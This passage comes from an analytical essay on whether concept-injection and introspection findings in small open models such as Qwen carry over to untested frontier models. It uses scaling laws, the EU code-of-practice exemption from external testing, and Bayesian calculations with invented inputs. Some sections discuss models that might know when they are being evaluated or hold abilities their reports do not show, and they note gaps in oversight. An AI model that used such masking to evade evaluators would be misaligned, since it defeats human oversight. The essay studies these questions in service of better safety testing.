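One improvement is to replace the shared average with a shared curve, so that the forecast can depend on how capable a model is. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Scaling laws usually require researchers to train a series of models of different sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used about 100 models that were already public. They found that a few underlying measures of capability could account for nearly all the variation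 in the models' scores on standard benchmarks. In simplified form, with one such measure, their approach has two steps:

capability = a + b × log(training compute)

performance on a new task = σ(c + d × capability)

As in the DPO formula, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each family has its own a and b, since some developers get more capability from the same compute. All families share c and d, so two models with the same general capability should do about equally well on the new task, whoever made them.

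This worked well for several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly. Ruan and colleagues could predict their growth from weaker models. They also used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how it would perform on tasks that require a series of actions. A later method called Sloth (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) also uses a small set of underlying skills, and lets model families differ in how efficiently they turn size and training text into those skills.

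For injected concepts, the shared second step is the doubtful part. Llama-70B and Qwen-72B had similar scores on general benchmarks, yet the same document helped one and hurt the other. If post-training determines how much of the ability shows up in a model's answers, two equally capable models can give very different answers, and a curve based on capability won't explain the difference. The strength of the hidden signal might follow such a curve more closely than the answers do.

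To test whether results from weaker models predict those from the strongest, researchers would need injection results from dozens of models under one protocol, including several sizes from each family. They could then fit a curve to the results from all but the strongest models and check how well it predicts the rest. Current studies use too many different protocols for their results to be combined this way.

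### A legal test of similarity

European regulators have had to decide when one model can stand in for another. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places special duties on providers of the most advanced models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

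That chapter normally requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators must get adequate access, for example to a model's activations and logits and to the versions with the fewest safety restrictions. An evaluator would need such access to look for a masked capability. External testing is not required if the provider can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed.

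The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out the test in two parts. The first concerns the model used for comparison, called a "safe reference model". This model must have been on the market before the code was published, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The code assumes that providers know enough about their own models, and about any other model for which they have everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters.

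The second part compares the new model with the reference model. The provider must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that the provider could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

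This test fits the philosophical literature well in two ways. It compares models one risk at a time, so a model can be a good stand-in for questions about cyberattacks but a bad one for questions about manipulation. It also uses the safer direction of inference, because the code lets a provider extend a finding of acceptable risk to a model that is no more capable. An inference from Qwen to a frontier model goes from a weaker system to a stronger one, and under these rules an open 32B model could not serve as a safe reference model for a much more capable successor.

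The phrase "no known difference" is the weak point. Relying on it resembles simple induction, although the requirement to know the reference model well makes it much less risky. Benchmarks mostly score what a model writes, and models with similar benchmark scores can respond very differently to an injection. The code lists a model's ability to reason about itself, and to know whether someone is evaluating it, as a possible source of serious risk. If two models differed in such an ability but their answers didn't show it, the provider might not know about the difference. The exemption would then remove the external tests with access to activations, which would be the most likely to find it.

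## How far should a small-model finding move the estimate for a frontier model?

Suppose researchers find a hidden signal in a small open model, and you want to know how likely a frontier model is to have the same capability. Outsiders haven't tested the frontier model, so you have no direct evidence. You can estimate this with Bayes' rule once you put numbers on a few guesses. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the inference and are not estimates for Qwen, Claude or any other model.

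### A model with five inputs

The calculation needs three statements:

- S: the small model has the capability.
- F: the frontier model has the capability.
- E: researchers find a hidden signal in the small model.

| Input | What it means | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P(S) | The small model has the capability | 0.3 |
| P(F given S) | The frontier model has it if the small one does | 0.9 |
| P(F given not S) | The frontier model has it if the small one doesn't | 0.5 |
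| P(E given S) | The test finds a signal in a capable small model | 0.8 |
| P(E given not S) | The test finds a signal in an incapable small model | 0.4 or 0.05 |

Before the test, P(F) is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. The frontier-only hypothesis requires F to be true and S to be false, so its probability is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

Now the researchers find a signal. If their test often misfires, so that P(E given not S) is 0.4, then

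P(S given E) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.46

P(F given E) = 0.46 × 0.9 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.68

The table gives the full results, rounded to whole percentages.

| | Before the finding | After, test often misfires | After, clean test (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models have it | 27% | 42% | 79% |
| Only the frontier model has it | 35% | 27% | 6% |
| Only the small model has it | 3% | 5% | 9% |
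| Neither has it | 35% | 27% | 6% |
| Frontier model has it (F) | 62% | 68% | 85% |

The finding changes the estimates little if the test often gives wrong results. With the clean test, it multiplies the odds of F by about 3.4 and divides the odds of the frontier-only hypothesis by about 8. It is stronger evidence against "only frontier models have this" than for "frontier models have this too", because the frontier model was already fairly likely to have the capability, while the frontier-only hypothesis is true only if the small model lacks it. In percentage points, the probability of the frontier-only hypothesis falls by more than the probability of F rises whenever P(F given not S) is more than half of P(F given S).

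P(F) also can't rise above P(F given S), which is 90% here, so even if a perfect test found the capability in the small model, there would still be a 10% chance that the frontier model lacks it.

The model assumes that E depends on F only through S. Once you know whether the small model has the capability, knowing about the frontier model would not change how likely the signal is. Philosophers say that S "screens off" E from F. Fitelson had argued that evidence of evidence is not always evidence, but William Roche shows that it is under a condition of this kind. Concept injection only nearly meets the condition, because the document that helped the 32B Qwen included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. If Claude had failed Lindsey's test, Qwen would have seen a different prompt.

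The test's false-positive rate depends on what counts as a signal. Injection can push some models towards "yes" whatever the question, so the rate for a rise in "yes" answers alone should probably be set at 0.4 or more. The rate for probes can be even higher. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance, but in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the intervention, a probe told altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

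Ferrara concludes that the models contain the information but their reports don't include it. However, a probe would succeed in almost any network whose activations someone had just altered, whether or not the model itself could detect the change. The probe's success is therefore nearly as likely if the model lacks this ability as if it has it, so the estimate for a frontier model should barely change.

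### Which guesses matter most

One formula gives the change in P(F):

P(F given E) − P(F) = [P(S) × P(not S) / P(E)] × [P(E given S) − P(E given not S)] × [P(F given S) − P(F given not S)]

If the test doesn't distinguish capable small models from incapable ones, the middle bracket is zero and P(F) stays the same. P(F) also stays the same if the small model provides no evidence about the frontier model, because the last bracket is zero.

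The next table starts from the clean test and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Frontier model has it | Only the frontier model has it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% → 85% | 35% → 6% |
| P(E given not S) is 0.4 | 62% → 68% | 35% → 27% |
| P(E given S) is 0.4 | 62% → 81% | 35% → 11% |
| P(S) is 0.1 | 54% → 76% | 45% → 18% |
| P(S) is 0.7 | 78% → 89% | 15% → 1% |
| P(F given S) is 0.7 | 56% → 67% | 35% → 6% |
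| P(F given not S) is 0.2 | 41% → 81% | 14% → 3% |
| P(F given not S) is 0.8 | 83% → 89% | 56% → 10% |

Halving the test's chance of finding a real signal lowers the final estimate by only about 4 points, while frequent false positives lower it by about 16. A researcher who wants to change people's minds about frontier models should therefore usually put more effort into controls than into making the test more sensitive.

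P(F given not S) matters as much as P(F given S). The finding raises P(F) by 40 points for someone who thought the frontier model would probably lack the capability if the small one did. Someone who expected the frontier model to have it regardless learns little about F, but a lot about whether the capability is unique to the frontier. Both probabilities have to be estimated from comparisons between other models, and few good comparisons exist.

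### Learning about black holes from fluids

Physicists also study accessible systems to learn about inaccessible ones. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off heat radiation, but it is far too faint to measure. In 1981 William Unruh showed that the main steps of the calculation also apply to sound in a fluid flowing faster than sound. Experimenters can build such systems.

*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) uses a Bayesian model to work out when a result in a fluid supports the claim about black holes. It does so if both depend on a shared assumption, in this case that extremely high-frequency physics has little effect on the radiation. Similar equations alone provide no support. Experiments on further kinds of fluid raise the probability, but only up to a limit:

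largest possible rise = (1 − x) × (m₁ − m₀)

Here x is the prior probability of the shared assumption. The theory is right about black holes with probability m₁ if the assumption is true and m₀ if it is false. In the paper's examples, when x is above 0.5, three or four successful experiments are enough to get close to the limit.

For injected concepts, the shared assumption might be that ordinary preference training gives any sufficiently large model the ability to detect them. Suppose x is 0.6, and a frontier model has the ability with probability 0.9 if the assumption is true and 0.5 if it is false. P(F) then starts at 74% and can rise by at most 16 points, to 90%, however many open models show a signal.

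*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) objects that such reasoning is circular. An experiment on a fluid supports a claim about black holes only if the two share the relevant physics, and no experiment on fluids can show that they do. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) argues that an analogy can still provide some support even if it partly assumes what it sets out to show, and that the assumed link can be quite weak.

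The objection resembles the extrapolator's circle, but it seems less serious for language models because researchers can at least check how often the behaviour of small open models predicts that of very large open ones.

Someone who fully accepts the objection should still lower their estimate for the frontier-only hypothesis. If P(F given S) and P(F given not S) are both 0.62, a signal in the clean test leaves P(F) at 62% but lowers the probability of the frontier-only hypothesis from 43% to 8%. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* accepts that a sound experiment can provide a proof of concept, and this drop requires only a proof of concept in a small model.

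### Having the ability and reporting it

Lindsey counts only the introspection that a model reports, so his method could miss the capability in a frontier model. He notes that a model could in principle introspect without showing it, as people who can't speak or write presumably do.

Let r be the probability that a frontier model reports the capability if it has it. Then

P(frontier model reports it) = P(F) × r

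Finding a masked capability in a small model raises P(F), but it also lowers r if larger models share whatever hides the capability. Suppose the clean finding raises P(F) from 62% to 85% and lowers r from 0.5 to 0.3. The probability that the frontier model reports the capability then falls from 31% to 25.5%, while the probability that it has the capability and doesn't report it rises from 31% to 59.5%.

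How r changes depends on what hides the capability. If small models mainly struggle with the form of the question, r could be higher for a frontier model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls the ability to detect injections "substantially underelicited" and suggests that future models could show much more of it. That would also raise r.

A single test score can't separate the two factors. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) addresses a similar problem in testing AI systems by inferring several abilities at once from a system's pattern of successes and failures on tasks that place different demands on it. Two systems with similar overall scores can have very different abilities.

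To apply this to concept injection, researchers could ask the same model whether there was an injection, where it was, and which concept on a list it matched. They could also vary how much each question requires the model to make claims about itself. If a model failed only on questions that required such claims, it would probably have the ability but not report it.

### When five studies count as one

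Suppose five studies each find a signal, and each result is twice as likely if small models have the capability as if they don't. If the studies are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 2⁵ = 32. But if one artefact explains all five results, such as a shared steering method that pushes models towards "yes", the other four results are expected after the first whether or not small models have the capability. The combined ratio is then still 2.

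Most real cases lie somewhere in between. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which is about AI agents whose reports share a source, adapts a formula from survey sampling:

effective number of studies = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

m is the number of studies and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) shows that, in a simple model with normally distributed errors, the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio is proportional to this effective number. The table applies the formula to the five studies. The last column starts from P(F) = 62%, with the other inputs unchanged.

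| Correlation between errors | Effective number of studies | Combined likelihood ratio | P(F) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of studies would count as only five independent ones. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* warns that the formula doesn't suit every pattern of shared error, so these figures are rough.

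Small correlations can matter a lot when there are many observations. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) examines case-study research, in which several observations may come from the same interview or from documents that quote each other. In its main example, the likelihood ratio is 20.67 if the observations are independent, 13.78 if their correlation is 0.02, and 2.21 if it is 0.30.

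Lederman and Mahowald cite several of the other injection studies, and so does the latest version of the paper by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. This contradicts Ferrara, who says that at least five groups investigated Lindsey's question independently, because they cite him and not each other.

Shared methods matter more than citations. Lederman and Mahowald used Lindsey's prompt, included his 50 concepts among their 821, and built on code another researcher had written to repeat his experiment. Lindsey also co-wrote *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. If his prompt makes steered models more likely to accept odd claims, it could do so in all of these experiments.

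*Combining support for hypotheses over heterogeneous studies with Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2023) distinguishes direct replications, which mainly test whether a result was due to chance, from conceptual replications, which change the method and so guard against flaws in the original one. The Qwen experiment is partly a conceptual replication, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept much of Lindsey's wording but changed how they built the steering vectors, when they applied them and how they measured the answer. Their result therefore adds more to Lindsey's result than repeating his protocol would.

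### How much silence counts

Suppose a model denies every injection. If a capable model reports an injection with probability h and an incapable one with probability f, the likelihood ratio for n silent trials is

[(1 − h) / (1 − f)]ⁿ

If h is 20%, as it was for Claude Opus 4.1 at its best setting, and f is zero, ten silent trials give a likelihood ratio of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. That is fairly strong evidence against the capability and would lower P(F) from 85% to 38%.

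If h is 0.3% and f is 0.2%, as with Qwen's default prompt, even a capable model would almost always stay silent, so silent trials are weak evidence. A thousand of them give a likelihood ratio of only about 0.37, and it would take about 2,200 to match the ten trials in the other case.

The calculation with 20% also assumes that the test suits the model. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) studies a similar problem in language learning. A learner who has never heard a form has to judge whether the language forbids it or speakers had no occasion to use it. The paper's model has separate probabilities for whether the form is allowed, whether an occasion arises, and whether speakers use the form when it does.

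For an untested frontier model, suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers have picked an unsuitable layer or strength, or that post-training completely masks the answers. A capable model would then stay silent in every trial, so the likelihood ratio becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55

Ten silent trials now lower P(F) only from 85% to 76%. No number of further trials of the same kind can take the ratio below 0.5.

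Repeating one concept also makes trials less informative. Gemma 3 27B detected 38% of injections on average but never detected 63 of the 500 concepts. If other capable models are like it, and incapable ones never report an injection, ten trials without a report give a likelihood ratio of about 0.008 when each uses a random concept. If all ten use the same random concept, the ratio is at least 0.13, because about one concept in eight is never detected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found large differences between concepts. Gemma 3 12B correctly said where an injection was in 83.7% of trials with one set of concepts and 18.3% with another.

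Silence counts for more when researchers know that their test can detect the ability. Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report his interventions, and it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. He then ran an equivalence test on the untrained models, which limits how large an effect could be. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, their reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, and the test put their advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. For plain yes/no answers,

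AUROC − 0.5 = (h − f) / 2

where h is now the rate of "yes" with an intervention and f the rate without one. A model that reported 20% of interventions and raised no false alarms would have an advantage of 10 points, so the test rules out an average effect of that size. The 32B Qwen's default answers, at 0.3% and 0.2%, would have an advantage of only 0.05 points. A masked ability like Qwen's could therefore pass this test unnoticed.

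Ferrara's claim that current open models can't introspect on such changes is also too strong. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen in *Did I See It or Think It?* falls within his size range and reported 61% of concept injections. That study used a different kind of intervention, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Evidence about a trial and evidence about a model

In the study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, when Qwen is given the document on introspection and answers "yes", the odds that the trial had an injection rise by a factor of about 50. That factor doesn't apply to the odds that Qwen can detect injections, because a model without that ability could answer "yes" just as often if steering pushed it towards accepting strange claims.

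Under the default prompt, a "yes" is very weak evidence about any single trial. Yet a gap as small as Qwen's could be strong evidence of the ability if it appeared consistently across many concepts and if models without the ability almost never showed it. Judging whether Qwen has the ability therefore requires an estimate of how often a model without it would show the same gap. Qwen's own rates of "yes" can't provide that estimate, but control experiments can help.

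The silence calculation has the same weakness. The 0.2% is Qwen's own rate of "yes" answers without an injection. Using it for an incapable model that has received an injection assumes the injection doesn't affect that model's answer.

A low false-positive rate doesn't solve this problem either. Lederman and Mahowald ran so few control trials that the true rates for Qwen3-235B and Llama could be as high as about 10% and 6%. *Did I See It or Think It?* gives a much tighter estimate, with three false reports in 972 trials. More control trials like these make a "yes" better evidence that an injection occurred. But because control trials contain no injection, they don't show whether an injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" without detecting anything.

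### Are the numbers too precise?

Nobody has measured P(F given not S), and writing 0.5 makes a guess look like a measurement. The philosopher John Norton objects, more fundamentally, that Bayesian analysis can't properly represent having no evidence either way, and that it treats evidence that fails to support a hypothesis as evidence against it. If you know nothing about either model and give each of the four outcomes in the earlier table a probability of 25%, the odds are 3 to 1 against the frontier-only hypothesis, although you have no evidence against it.

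A range of inputs is more honest than a single set. Keep P(E given S) at 0.8, and let the other inputs vary as follows:

- P(S) from 0.1 to 0.5
- P(F given S) from 0.7 to 0.95
- P(F given not S) from 0.2 to 0.6
- P(E given not S) from 0.05 to 0.6

After a positive finding in a small model, the probability that a frontier model has the capability, P(F), could be anywhere from 26% to 93%. The finding could have raised it by less than one percentage point or by as much as 45 points. An estimate of 85% therefore depends on the assumptions of the person quoting it.

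Some results hold across the whole range. The finding always raises P(F) at least slightly, and never above P(F given S). The proportional fall in the frontier-only hypothesis doesn't depend on any guess about the frontier model:

P(frontier-only given E) / P(frontier-only) = P(E given not S) / P(E)

With P(S) at 0.3, the ratio is 0.77 for the test that often misfires and 0.18 for the clean one. The ratio doesn't depend on beliefs about frontier models, so people who disagree about those models should still agree on how much the finding weakens the frontier-only hypothesis if they agree about the small model and the test.
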